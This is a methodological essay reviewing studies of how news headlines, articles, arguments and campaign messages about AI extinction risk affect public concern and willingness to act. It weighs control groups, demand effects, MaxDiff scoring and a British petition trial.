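Many critics had such institutional effects in mind. An essay in Noema argued that extinction talk could distract regulators, the public and AI researchers. Of these groups, the experiments cover only the public. Sætra and Danaher (2023), in *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*, cited the computer scientist Mark Riedl's argument that research funding and attention are limited. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, the House of Lords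 also said that exaggerated fears about human existence must not distract policymakers from cyber attacks, child abuse material and disinformation.

Sætra and Danaher thought ordinary risk management could make some of this disagreement easier to resolve. Companies routinely plot very different dangers on one chart, by likelihood and impact, and respond to each in proportion. A chemical manufacturer can prepare for spills this year while planning for the end of its business model. People on both sides could then debate whether regulators lack the capacity to handle both present harms and existential risk. Sætra and Danaher doubted this would satisfy people who regard talk of existential risk as a political project, because those people think it is harmful to include existential risk in the assessment at all.

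Swoboda and colleagues gave the fullest reply to the institutional version. For each supposed effect of extinction talk, they asked whether it had happened, whether such talk had caused it, and whether it would distract anyone from present harms. They cited laws on present harms and noted that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill on catastrophic risks from the largest models, objecting partly that it overlooked smaller, specialised systems. They added that search interest in AI ethics had grown or held steady, and that organisations working on it were still receiving grants.

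This evidence helps rebut the claim that people have stopped paying attention to present harms, but it is weaker against the claim that those harms would otherwise have received more attention. ChatGPT increased interest in nearly everything to do with AI, so searches for AI ethics could have risen by less than they otherwise would have. Swoboda and colleagues gave training data as an example of a possible trade-off. Someone focused on current harms might want to spend money removing bias and abuse from it, while someone focused on existential risk might expect that to achieve little.

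Total funding for AI work may not be fixed, however. If a foundation has set aside $10 million for AI, each dollar it spends on extinction research leaves one less for work on bias. But fear of extinction might persuade the foundation to open a second AI programme, in which case both causes may gain. To tell which happens, researchers would need to follow the same funders over time and estimate what they would have done without the extinction debate.

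News coverage could be studied similarly. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) compares how outlets in six countries cover AI risks, which can show what each country's press emphasises. Showing that extinction coverage displaces stories about present harms would require more, such as counting those stories before and after a sudden burst of extinction coverage. Researchers would also have to account for the event that caused the burst, because a new AI model, for example, can prompt stories of both kinds.

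Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist and prominent critic, has changed his mind about both versions of the distraction argument. In 2023 he co-wrote *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, which argued that extreme future risks should be part of the conversation but should not dominate it. When Hoes and Gilardi's paper appeared, he said publicly that he had been wrong about the distraction argument, though he had changed his mind more than a year earlier. He distinguished individual opinions from the coalitions that influence policy, and thought the fear about coalitions had not come true either. He argued that since the Biden administration's executive order on AI, advocates of AI safety and AI ethics had often benefited from each other's efforts despite their reluctance to work together.

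Others still argue that attention to existential risk distracts from present harms. In *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025), AlgorithmWatch takes long-term risks seriously but objects to the outsized attention given to superintelligence while existing systems need urgent governance. El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, called existential risk an ideological distraction seven months after the experiments were published. Both claims are mainly about what dominates public debate, so the survey results do not refute them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly argues that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individual minds but do not show what happens to funding, expertise and regulatory attention.

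### News about benefits and news about risks

A 2025 experiment in the journal *Science Communication* compared the benefits of AI with its risks, so it cannot show whether extinction or present harm makes the stronger message.

The researchers surveyed Americans in May 2024. Everyone read a one-sentence definition of AI, and the control group read nothing more. A second group read a 426-word mock news article about how AI would improve health care, work, public safety and education. A third read a 405-word article covering the same topics negatively. On education, for example, the favourable article said AI would personalise teaching, while the unfavourable one said students might never learn to write and would spend more time with devices than with teachers.

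On a seven-point scale, the risk article lowered people's expectations of AI's effects on daily life by 0.80 points, and the benefit article raised them by 0.40. The risk article also increased support for federal regulation by 0.21 points, while the benefit article did not reduce it. Readers of the risk article became less confident that science solves more problems than it creates, and more inclined to say that scientists should understand all possible problems before releasing new AI applications.

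These are large effects for a single text, partly because the questions about daily life covered the same topics as the articles. The comparison with the control group is also flawed, because the researchers removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on the article, and the control group had no article to read. The final control group had 1,330 people, while the benefit group had 829 and the risk group 877. If the groups started out equal in size, the rule probably removed many impatient people from the reading groups and left similar people in the control group. Comparing the two articles with each other is safer, since both groups faced the same rule. Their expectations about daily life differed by 1.20 points.

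An earlier experiment, *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, found little effect, possibly because its messages were only one sentence long. They presented AI either as social progress or as a Pandora's box. Support for developing AI was 59% after the hopeful sentence, 55% after the frightening one and 58% with neither. The frightening sentence warned both that AI would disrupt lives and that it "could spell the end of humanity", so the researchers could not separate the effect of mentioning present disruption from that of mentioning extinction. Adding pictures of menacing film robots made no difference.

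Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, made a similar comparison with 2,142 Americans, presenting AI's effects on the environment as either good or bad. The favourable message reduced support for regulation, unlike the favourable article in the *Science Communication* experiment. A message about one specific benefit may reduce support for a related rule more than general optimism does, but the two studies differ in too many other ways to establish this.

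### The need for a replication

No independent team appears to have repeated Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, and the public they studied in early 2024 had heard much less about extinction than people have now. By September 2026, Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that people outside the laboratories increasingly hear such warnings as a safety alarm, as if they had been told that a new aircraft had a one-in-ten chance of disaster. Five more headlines might now add little to what people already believe. They might also affect views of present harms more strongly, if readers now see extinction as a real possibility instead of science fiction.

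Besides checking whether the earlier estimates still hold, researchers could show some people a mixture of extinction and present-harm headlines, as a real news site would, and compare them with people who saw only one kind. They could also ask participants to divide a fixed budget between the two problems, and ask again a week later. If ratings varied as much as in Study 3, researchers would need about four times as many people per group to halve the width of that study's intervals. That would let them detect or rule out the small distraction effect that the 2024 experiments leave possible.

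## Testing articles, videos and arguments that AI could cause extinction

Hoes and Gilardi had a control group, so they could conclude that extinction headlines made readers rate AI as more dangerous. Other researchers have tested whether the case for extinction risk changes people's views at all. Some of these studies had no control group, and the results look contradictory. In one study, 79% of participants said they had become more concerned, while in another the average estimate of the danger rose by about one percentage point.

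### News items and videos

The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns for public awareness of threats to human survival, surveyed 500 people in the United States and the Netherlands in December 2022. Alexia Georgiadis wrote up the study, and *Paper Summary* (Otto, 2023) gives the main results. Each of ten groups of 50 people saw one real article or video. These included a CNN clip about Stephen Hawking's warnings, a video by the YouTuber PewDiePie, a 500-word Vox explainer, and articles from two Dutch newspapers.

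Before and after seeing the item, participants listed, in their own words, the three events they thought most likely to cause human extinction within 100 years, and estimated the percentage chance that AI would do so. Afterwards, 40% of participants named AI for the first time or ranked it higher than before, and the figure for individual items ranged from 26% to 64%. The average estimate rose from 13.5% to 20.3%.

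Only about 7% of the Americans and 11% of the Dutch had named AI beforehand, so roughly three in ten participants must have added it to their lists. This large change may only show that AI was on their minds. Someone who has just read that AI could end humanity will easily think of it when asked for three causes, even if the article did not convince them. A control group that read about supervolcanoes would help to settle this. If 30% of that group added supervolcanoes to their lists, the increase for AI would seem to come mostly from recall.

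Memory is a weaker explanation for the 6.8-point rise in the average percentage, because that question named AI both times. But the study had no control group, so the rise could still reflect a demand effect or further thought.

Readers wanted to know which item to share. One suggested that the CNN clip had done especially well because of Hawking's reputation. Jakub Kraus replied that a CNBC article mostly about Hawking had done unremarkably, and that most of the CNN clip was an interview with James Barrat, a documentary filmmaker who speaks very well. Groups of 50 can seldom settle such questions. If the true figure were 40% for every item, the standard error for each group would be

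√(0.4 × 0.6/50) ≈ 7 percentage points,

and the best and worst of ten groups would typically differ by about 21 points. The actual gap was 38 points, so the items probably did differ in their effects, but the study cannot show why.

In April 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory repeated the exercise with 350 Americans and seven items. The share who named AI for the first time or ranked it higher ranged from about 30% for two Fox News items to 52% for one from *The Economist*. The Observatory suggested that trusted outlets are more persuasive. But if all seven items had the same effect, chance alone would typically produce a spread of about 19 points, so the 22-point spread is little evidence that they differed. On the percentage question, the Fox News video did about as well as *The Economist*. The study added a rating of concern from 0 to 10, which rose by 0.7 to 1.5 points depending on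 the item.

The 2022 study also found that videos raised the average percentage by 4.8 points more than articles did. Only three of its ten items were videos, so this result may reflect those three videos rather than video in general, which is the weakness Wells and Windschitl described.

### The open question over time

The answers people gave before seeing any item also measure public opinion, and the Observatory has continued to ask Americans for their three likely causes of extinction. The share naming AI was 7% in December 2022, 12% in April 2023, 15% in April 2024 and 24% in December 2025. It reached 34% in 2026, according to the Existential Risk Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*. "Robots" and "computers" count as AI, but "technology" does not. (An early write-up described the first increase, from 6.9% to 12.3%, as growth of 178%. It was 78%.)

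The last two surveys had 300 people each, so the latest rise of 10 points has a 95% confidence interval of about 3 to 17 points and is unlikely to be due to chance. The Observatory's claim that awareness is rising faster has weaker support, because it depends heavily on the December 2025 figure of 24%. The true figure could have been 28%, which is within that survey's margin of error. Awareness would then have risen by 13 points in the previous 20 months and 6 points in the months since, at about the same monthly pace.

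The headline also refers to the American public, but the participants came from Prolific and the Observatory did not describe any weighting. In a comment on the 2022 study, Peter Wildeford warned that Prolific's participants are unusually liberal and educated, and that 74% of them had voted for Joe Biden over Donald Trump. If the mix of participants has stayed much the same, the survey can still show the trend correctly even if its percentages don't match the public's. The 2026 report did not treat the 34% as very meaningful by itself.

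Rethink Priorities asked 1,452 British adults nearly the same question in summer 2024. After weighting the answers to match the population, it estimated that 9% would name AI, compared with 58% for climate change, 42% for nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction, and 37% for pandemics. When the pollster YouGov offered people a list of threats in 2023, about 17% picked AI. Rethink Priorities suggested that some people find the idea plausible only once somebody mentions it, and that others leave it out because they are afraid of looking silly.

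"Awareness" is therefore a misleading name for what the question measures. A commenter on the Existential Risk Observatory's *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* pointed out that a person may know the argument about AI and still think three other dangers more likely. AI can also enter a person's top three because they rank another danger lower. In the British survey, voters for the right-wing party Reform UK tended to name AI most often, and Rethink Priorities suspected that this was because they named climate change less.

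### Short arguments and small shifts

*What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes four polls in which AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, tested written arguments on about 570 Americans. Participants estimated the chance that very advanced AI would cause humanity to "go extinct or be substantially disempowered", read one argument, and then estimated the chance again.

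In the main poll of 500 people, 20% raised their estimates, 15% lowered them and 65% gave the same answer. The average rose by about 1.3 points, from 24%. If the roughly 175 people who changed their answers had been equally likely to raise or lower them, a split at least this uneven would occur about 6% of the time. The poll is therefore weak evidence that the arguments raised estimates at all.

This result also shows why testers should report decreases. The Observatory counted people as more aware if their answer to its percentage question rose, and grouped decreases with no change. By that rule, AI Impacts could have reported that its arguments raised awareness in 20% of participants. Vasco Grilo raised this objection, and Otto replied that the full paper also compared average changes.

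In an earlier round with 40 people, AI Impacts had listed counterarguments under each argument. For example, *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* answers the argument that AI will intensify competition that is bad for everyone involved by saying that AI's effect on most competitive situations is unclear. In this round, 21 people lowered their estimates, seven raised them and 12 did not change them. When AI Impacts removed the counterarguments, estimates rose overall. The comparison is between rounds rather than randomly assigned groups, but it suggests that campaigners' arguments may be less persuasive when audiences also hear counterarguments, as they usually will.

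The answer format also affected the results. People who used a slider changed their answers more often in both directions, probably because it is hard to hit the same number twice. People who chose from buttons showing ranges gave much lower initial estimates. AI Impacts thought that buttons for "under 1%" and "1–5%" made low answers seem more acceptable. Buttons also distort the size of a change. One covered 5% to 25%, so a change from 6% to 24% would not show up, while a change from 24% to 26% would.

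The argument from expert opinion did worst, although campaigners often use it. Its example of the substantial probability that experts assign to extinction was 5%. A commenter on the AI Impacts post noticed that many participants' initial estimates were well above 5%, so the argument would count as a failure if it moved them towards the experts' figure.

AI Impacts also included a sham argument, which said only that AI might contribute a lot to music production. It had the same introduction as the others, which presented it as a reason to think AI might threaten humanity. Participants rated it the third most compelling of the eleven arguments, but it ranked third from last at raising estimates. With about 45 people per argument, these rankings are mostly noise. The compellingness ratings are especially hard to interpret because a participant could find the argument convincing as a claim about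 music.

Still, a sham argument is a useful control. Participants in every group see the same introduction and answer the same question twice, so any change caused by those steps should appear in the sham group too. Subtracting the sham group's change from the change in the other groups leaves the effect of the real arguments' content. This correction can raise or lower the estimated effect. If estimates in the sham group had fallen by 2 points, an average rise of 1.3 points after the real arguments would imply an effect of 3.3 points.

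### Two larger tests with control groups

Alexander tested five essays on more than 3,600 readers of his blog and reported the results in Slate Star Codex's *AI Persuasion Experiment Results* (2016). The last digit of each reader's birth date determined which essay they read. Four essays argued that AI is dangerous, and the fifth, a placebo, was about whether we live in a simulation. Average concern about AI risk rose by half a point on a ten-point scale. The four AI essays were about equally persuasive, and their readers were significantly more concerned afterward than the placebo group.

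Only half the participants rated their concern before reading, because Alexander worried that they would remember the number and feel they ought to raise it. The half who did changed in the same way as everyone else. But one commenter pointed out that participants could easily tell that an essay was trying to persuade them and might have agreed a little more out of politeness, which this check would not detect. The commenter wondered whether someone "less beloved" by the participants would get the same result.

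*Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk* describes an experiment from Johanna's dissertation at the University of Oxford. She randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or to read one of three articles about catastrophic risks from AI: a fearful one, a hopeful one, or one that moved from fear to hope. After the fearful article, 9% of readers rated the existential risk from AI as extremely high, compared with 2% of the control group. The share who rated it extremely low was a third of the control group's. Otto observed in a comment that the study cannot show that fear itself made the difference, because it used only one article for each tone. It is still good evidence that a single article can change how people rate the risk.

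### Demand effects

Politeness of this kind is a demand effect, and a control group does not fully deal with it if only the other groups read something persuasive. De Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026) reviewed the evidence on demand effects in *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects* and concluded that these effects are usually limited and that good design is normally enough to deal with them.

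Much of the reassurance about demand effects comes from online studies. In *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, Mummolo and Peterson (2018) repeated five experiments with more than 12,000 participants and told a random subset what the researchers expected to find. This did not change the results, and even paying people to answer as the researchers expected did not consistently produce demand effects.

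*Hey, participants in survey experiments aren't paying attention* (2019) discusses this finding alongside work by a researcher named Sood on how noisy online surveys are. Another possible explanation is that participants did not act on the hypothesis because they had barely read it. If so, they may barely read the messages either, and online tests would understate how much an article affects someone who reads it properly.

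A tester who remains worried can measure the problem by creating it on purpose, as de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2017), in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, proposed. Suppose a tester tells half of each group that the researchers expect high estimates of extinction risk, and the other half that they expect low ones. The averages might come out like this:

| | Told to expect high answers | Told to expect low answers |
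|---|---|---|
| Read the article | 22% | 19% |
| Control | 17% | 14% |

The least favourable comparison, between article readers who heard "low" and control participants who heard "high", still gives an effect of 2 points (19 − 17). The most favourable, between article readers who heard "high" and control participants who heard "low", gives 8 points (22 − 14). If participants in an ordinary study feel no more pressure than these participants did, the article's true effect is between 2 and 8 points.

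Asking the same question twice is a separate concern, but it seems to do less harm than many researchers feared. In *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications*, Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler (2025) ran six experiments on 13,163 Americans and randomly varied whether participants answered the outcome question beforehand. Asking it beforehand made the estimated effects slightly smaller, but so much more precise that the researchers still recommend it in most cases. These results don't show that before-and-after studies without a comparison are reliable, because the experiments compared answers to different messages or wordings, so a change common to all participants would have cancelled out.

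### Asking people how much they have changed

Wilson had 100 participants, 20 of them friends and family, each read one of four texts: a summary of expert opinion, an explanation of how AI can take its goals too literally, an analogy about superintelligence, or a story in which humans gradually lose control. To avoid asking the same question twice, he asked them directly how the reading had affected their concern, and 79% said they had become more concerned.

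*Asking About Attitude Change* (Graham and Coppock, 2021) found that many people answer such questions by stating their opinion instead of how it has changed. In 2017 a pollster asked Alabama voters whether allegations of sexual misconduct against Senate candidate Roy Moore made them more or less likely to support him, and 29% said "more likely". Graham and Coppock interpreted this as meaning that these voters supported Moore anyway. Similarly, a participant who had worried about AI for years could tell Wilson that the reading had made them more concerned even if it had not.

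Graham and Coppock recommend asking people for their current view and then what it would have been without the information. In their experiments, this came closer to the true effect than asking directly whether their view had changed, though they do not claim that people always guess correctly. In an example about a new Covid-19 variant from SurveyMonkey's *How to ask about attitude change*, 39% of people said they had become more concerned when asked directly, compared with 17% in the two-step format.

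Wilson also misread an effect size of 0.228 (Cohen's *f*) as proof that the readings had a moderate effect on concern. This figure measures how much the four groups differed from one another, so it would have been close to zero if every text had raised concern by the same large amount. The story about losing control did best and the explanation of literal goals did worst, but the differences were not statistically significant. With 25 people per text, the study could reliably detect only differences of at least about 0.8 standard deviations.

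### An audience that chose to come

In March 2026, about 180 people attended an event at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Soares spoke for 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions at the end. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) asked attendees before and after the event how likely AI was to cause extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, assuming companies proceed largely unimpeded.

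Kestin and Soares could match both answers for 89 people. The average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%: 29 people moved up, six moved down and 54 didn't change. They calculated that this pattern was 3,734 times as likely if upward moves were the norm as if both directions were equally likely. That is very strong evidence that answers rose, but it doesn't show why. Attendees had just spent an hour with the author, and Kestin and Soares acknowledged that some may have felt social pressure, even though the poll was anonymous. Mummolo and Peterson's reassuring result may not apply here, because it came from people alone at their computers.

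These attendees were also far from typical. Their average estimate was already 50% when they arrived, while the median AI researcher had answered 5% to a similar question in 2023. The estimated change may still be accurate for the people in the room, but it is a poor guide to anyone else because they chose to attend. It could overstate or understate the effect on other people, since those who attend such a talk may be easier to persuade but their estimates have less room to rise.

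Another 40 people answered only the first poll. Some may have left early because the talk did not impress them. If none of the 40 changed their minds, the average rise among everyone who answered the first poll would be 4.4 points instead of 6.4.

People new to the subject appeared to change their estimates most. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about it, 60% raised their estimates and nobody lowered them. None of the ten self-described experts raised theirs, and two lowered them. But Kestin and Soares asked about prior knowledge only after the event, so people whose minds the talk had changed might have underestimated how much they knew beforehand.

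An organiser could add a control group by holding the event twice. People would register as available for both dates, a lottery would assign them to one, and everyone would answer the questions between the two events. Since both groups would consist of people who wanted to come, a difference between their answers would show the first event's effect, though only on such people.

### Experts who hardly moved

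*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)* (Field, 2025) included a small reading experiment in a survey of 111 people with a research or professional background in AI. Participants rated nine statements, such as "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated", before and after reading one of four randomly assigned texts. Three were warnings, written by Stuart Russell (a co-author of a leading AI textbook), Leopold Aschenbrenner (who described an imagined near future) and Bill Joy (whose older essay was mostly about other technologies). The fourth, a *WIRED* article about preventing misuse of AI, did not mention extinction and served as a baseline.

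Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but no text had a significant effect. The experiment was too small to support Field's interpretation that experts hold firm and coherent worldviews, though they may. Only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 per text. Answers to the statement about overstated risks had a standard deviation of 1.19 on a five-point scale, so even if the two sets of answers were strongly correlated, the experiment could reliably detect only differences between two texts of about 0.7 points or more. It would usually have missed an effect the size of the half-point rise that Alexander found on a ten-point scale, which is equivalent to about 0.2 points here.

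### Why large and tiny changes can both be right

| Study | Participants | Control | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Otto | 500 Americans and Dutch | None | Average chance of extinction up 6.8 points |
| AI Impacts, main poll | 500 Americans | Sham argument | Average chance of extinction or disempowerment up 1.3 points |
| Wilson | 100 Americans | None | 79% said they were more concerned |
| Kestin and Soares | 89 attendees | None | Average chance of extinction or disempowerment up 6.4 points |
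| Field | 87 AI experts | Article on misuse of AI | No significant change |
| Slate Star Codex | About 3,600 blog readers | Unrelated essay | Concern up 0.5 points on a ten-point scale |

Some of these figures count the people who changed their estimates, and others measure the average size of the change. If 79% of people raised their estimates by 2 percentage points and the rest didn't change theirs, the average would rise by only 1.6 points. Wilson's large majority and AI Impacts' small average could therefore reflect similar reactions. A small average can also result from large changes in opposite directions. AI Impacts would have found the same average rise of 1.3 points if 20% of people had raised their estimates by 14 points and 15% had lowered theirs by 10.

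AI Impacts showed people a brief written argument, while the Harvard audience spent an hour with a speaker who could answer their objections. That may be one reason counterarguments lowered estimates in AI Impacts' first round but not at Harvard. A commenter on the AI Impacts post had suggested following each counterargument with a response, which is roughly what happened at Harvard.

The date of a test also matters. In December 2022, few Americans named AI as a likely cause of extinction, so an article could introduce the idea to most of its readers. By 2026, a third of the Observatory's participants named it without prompting. The same article might now have a smaller average effect, even if it is just as persuasive to people who haven't heard the argument.

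Two of these results would conflict only if similar people had seen the same message and answered the same question at about the same time. A tester could compare the messages directly by randomly assigning people from one sample to the CNN clip, a written argument from AI Impacts or the sham argument about music, then asking everyone to type a percentage in a text box. If the clip still changed people's answers by several points more than the written argument did, differences in the audience or the question could not explain the gap.

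## Asking which message would make people act

People can become more worried about AI and still do nothing. Two studies examined which messages would get them to act, and extinction came last in both. Opponents of extinction messaging often cite the two together, although their methods differ. In the American study, people compared short messages and picked the most and least compelling. In the British trial, people read about harms from AI, and researchers measured how willing they were to act.

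### Eighteen messages in competition

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* reports the American study, which Philip Trippenbach of the Seismic Foundation ran with three colleagues in October 2025. The foundation works to engage the public with AI risk. The team wrote three messages on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health, and weapons of mass destruction. They kept the 18 messages similar in length and varied the tactics, which included stating a risk, appealing to consensus and telling a story.

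The 1,063 respondents came from online panels, and the researchers weighted the answers by gender, age, region, education and 2024 presidential vote. In each of 15 questions, respondents saw four of the 18 messages, chosen at random, and picked the most and least compelling. This method is called maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff.

Messages about jobs ranked first and those about children second. The three messages about children also had the most consistent scores. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did modestly well. People more often picked messages on the other three themes as the least persuasive, and existential risk had the lowest average score.

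### How a MaxDiff score works

On an ordinary rating scale, many people give nearly everything a 6 or a 7, which makes good messages hard to tell apart. With MaxDiff, respondents have to choose between messages. The method also collects a lot of data from few people. The 1,063 respondents answered 15,945 questions with four messages in each, so each of the 18 messages appeared about 3,540 times, or a little over three times per person.

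The simplest score is

(times chosen best − times chosen worst) / times shown.

A message that people chose as best 1,240 times and as worst 530 times would score 710/3,540, or 0.20. If the two counts were reversed, it would score −0.20. Trippenbach and colleagues do not give their formula, but this one fits their interpretation of a zero score, which is that people chose the message as best about as often as they chose it as worst.

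Every question produces exactly one best and one worst message, so if all messages appear equally often, their scores must average zero. Some messages will score below zero even if all 18 are excellent. In an invented example, 20% of people would sign a petition without reading any message, and the table gives the share who would sign after reading one message on each theme.

| Theme | Every message helps | No message helps |
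|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 32% | 20% |
| Children | 31% | 19% |
| Weapons of mass destruction | 30% | 18% |
| Inequality | 29% | 17% |
| Mental health | 28% | 16% |
| Existential risk | 27% | 15% |

If people's choices matched these figures, MaxDiff would rank the themes the same way in both cases, even though the existential risk message gains seven signatures per hundred readers in one case and loses five in the other. Last place shows that people found a message less compelling than the alternatives, but it doesn't show that the message has no effect or puts people off.

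The scores do not measure the size of a difference in persuasiveness either. If everyone thought one message was very slightly weaker than the other 17, they would pick it as the worst every time they saw it, giving it the lowest possible score, −1. Trippenbach and colleagues present MaxDiff as a way to measure the relative strength of messages. A wider gap between scores usually means that more people share a preference, but a campaign cannot use it to estimate how many more signatures a message would get.

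Chance differences between respondents add little error. The standard error of a message's score would be about 0.012 if people chose at random, and about 0.024 if each person were perfectly consistent about a message, because repeated answers would then add no information. Weighting would raise both figures somewhat. The choice of messages is a larger source of error, because each theme's average depends on only three texts.

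One of the three mental health messages did so badly that it pulled down the average for the whole theme. It read, "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore." Without it, the theme's average would have been about zero, and mental health would probably have finished ahead of inequality.

Dropping the weakest message from only one theme can mislead, since every theme would look better without its weakest message. The fair approach is to plot all 18 scores and see whether all three existential risk messages did badly or whether one was a low outlier, like the therapist message.

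### Differences between groups

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* reports in its abstract that existential risk was the worst theme "across all demographics", but its results section shows the theme last or second to last in most groups and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. That exception matters to organisations that recruit at universities. But if about one respondent in eight was that young, the group had only about 130 people and standard errors nearly three times those of the full sample, so the theme's fourth place could easily be luck.

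People aged 65 and over responded most strongly to messages about children and jobs, and people aged 25 to 34 responded most strongly to messages about inequality. Messages about weapons of mass destruction appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents. With six themes compared across many groups, some of these patterns probably arose by chance.

The abstract also describes two groups as receptive to messages about everyday harms. "Tech-Positive Urbanites" are educated, politically active AI users who worry about their own jobs, while "World Guardians" are older and more affluent, and worry more about society. Trippenbach and colleagues identified these groups in a separate survey of about 10,000 people in five countries. They sorted respondents into 20 segments by attitude, then selected segments that were concerned about AI and likely to take civic action. The survey shows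 what the two groups worry about, but the researchers did not report how either group responded to the 18 messages. World Guardians also worried about existential risks, so it is not obvious that they would prefer a message about jobs.

### Whether people can tell what persuades them

Trippenbach and colleagues wanted to know which messages would make people most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative. But respondents only compared messages, and the researchers did not record whether anyone signed or contacted anybody. To predict action from these comparisons, we have to assume that people can recognise which messages will make them act.

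Daniel O'Keefe, who co-wrote the review of message design choices described earlier, examined that assumption in *Message Pretesting Using Assessments of Expected or Perceived Persuasiveness* (2018). He collected 151 pairs of messages for which researchers had measured both how persuasive people thought each message was and how persuasive it actually was. The message people thought was more persuasive actually was in 58% of the pairs, compared with about 50% expected by chance.

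Suppose the better of two messages would win a campaign ten more signatures per hundred readers. Choosing by coin toss would lose five signatures per hundred on average, compared with always choosing correctly. Relying on people's judgements would mean choosing wrongly 42% of the time and losing 4.2, so asking people would gain the campaign 0.8 signatures per hundred readers over a coin toss.

The 58% figure probably understates how well people judge, because the tests of actual persuasiveness contain errors too. Suppose each test identified the truly better message 75% of the time, and people's judgements were right with probability *a*. The two would then agree with probability

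0.75*a* + 0.25(1 − *a*).

Setting this equal to 0.58 gives *a* = 0.66. On that assumption, people would pick the better message about two times in three, which is useful but far from reliable.

An earlier review, *The Relationship Between the Perceived and Actual Effectiveness of Persuasive Messages* (Dillard, Weber and Vail, 2007), combined 40 studies and found an average correlation of 0.41 between perceived and actual effectiveness. But a correlation across people doesn't show which message changes more minds. People who already want AI regulation will tend both to call a message about it persuasive and to support regulation afterwards, whichever message they read. That produces a positive correlation within each message, even if the message with the higher average rating changes fewer minds.

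AI Impacts' participants, for instance, found the sham argument about music compelling, though it was among the worst at raising their estimates of the danger. In focus groups run for the Seismic Foundation, participants cared deeply about their jobs but seldom connected the threat to them with political action, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. So people may find the jobs theme, which won the MaxDiff test, compelling but respond by retraining rather than by acting politically.

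MaxDiff is still useful. A strong preference shared by most people may predict persuasion better than a narrow lead, and the method needs far fewer respondents than a randomised test. If 20% of people would sign a petition without a message, a randomised test would need about 1,100 people per group to detect a rise to 25% with 80% power. Testing one message from each of six themes against a control group would therefore take about 7,700 people. MaxDiff compared 18 messages with about a seventh of that number. A campaign could use it to draw up a shortlist, then assign those messages at random and count signatures. The shortlist should include an extinction message even if it ranked last, so that the test also checks whether the ranking was right.

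### The British trial

Social Change Lab, a British organisation that researches social movements, designed a study that comes closer to measuring action. Its funding proposal on Manifund, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, describes the original plan. Researchers would divide respondents among eight conditions and test messages about harms such as job losses, AI warfare, surveillance and existential risks. They would record what people intended to do and whether they took a concrete step, such as signing a petition or joining a campaign group.

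A technology founder summarised the completed trial on the forum LessWrong, in *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*. The Lab ran it in March 2026 with 3,467 British adults, and it was both randomised and preregistered. The founder reported an index of willingness to act for four of the framings:

| Framing | Index |
|---|---|
| Environmental harms | 100 |
| Job loss | 58 |
| Harm to relationships | 38 |
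| Human extinction | 14 |

Extinction came last among the framings tested. Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher who opposes much of the campaign to slow AI, described what appears to be the same trial in *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public* (2026). He wrote that AI-enabled warfare and environmental concerns resonated better than extinction, and that job loss and harm to children also motivated people. The founder, however, wrote that the trial did not cover children's use of AI companions. Both accounts could be right if the Lab tested a different harm to children, or if respondents raised the subject themselves.

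It is tempting to read 14 out of 100 as meaning that 14% of people were willing to act, or that extinction messages work a seventh as well as environmental ones. Neither follows unless zero on the index has the right meaning. The Lab cannot simply have stretched the scale from the worst framing to the best, because the worst would then have scored zero. Here are three invented sets of results that would all produce scores of 100 and 14:

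| What zero represents | Would act after environmental message | Would act after extinction message |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody would act | 35% | 5% |
| A control group in which 20% would act | 35% | 22% |
| A control group in which 20% would act | 22% | 20.3% |

In the top row, the extinction message does far worse than the environmental one, and it puts people off if 20% would have acted without any message. In the middle row, the extinction message helps slightly and the environmental message helps a lot. In the bottom row, neither message makes much difference, and the gap of 86 index points amounts to fewer than two people in a hundred. The index could also be an average of several outcomes, in which case 14 would not translate simply into a percentage. The founder didn't give the underlying percentages or a control group's result, so the figure can be used to rank the messages but not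 to judge how well extinction messages work.

It is also unclear whether each participant read about one harm or several. The funding proposal describes a split sample, which normally means that each person reads about only one. But the founder wrote that the Lab measured willingness to act on different harms after people had spent time reading about "each", which could mean that everyone read about several. If so, extinction might have done badly partly because people were comparing it with more familiar problems, as they were in the MaxDiff study.

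If the Lab kept eight separate groups of equal size, each had about 433 people. With a quarter signing a petition, the trial could reliably detect only differences of about eight percentage points or more between two groups. It could therefore easily miss a smaller difference that would matter to a campaign, and the order of framings in the middle of the ranking would be uncertain.

### What the petition adds

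By the end of the trial, more than a quarter of participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation. The founder took this as proof that the results were not merely hypothetical, and it does show that many participants were willing to do more than answer survey questions. But the figure covers everyone in the trial, so it does not show which framing led more people to sign. For example, the overall figure could be just over a quarter if 28% had signed after the environmental message and 24% after the extinction message. It also includes people who would have signed without seeing any message.

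The useful figures would be the share who signed after each framing and the share who signed without reading about any harm. Boffa, Levi and colleagues (2026) recorded signatures on Change.org petitions in a preregistered experiment on AI and jobs with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. Signing a petition takes little effort, but it does require respondents to act.

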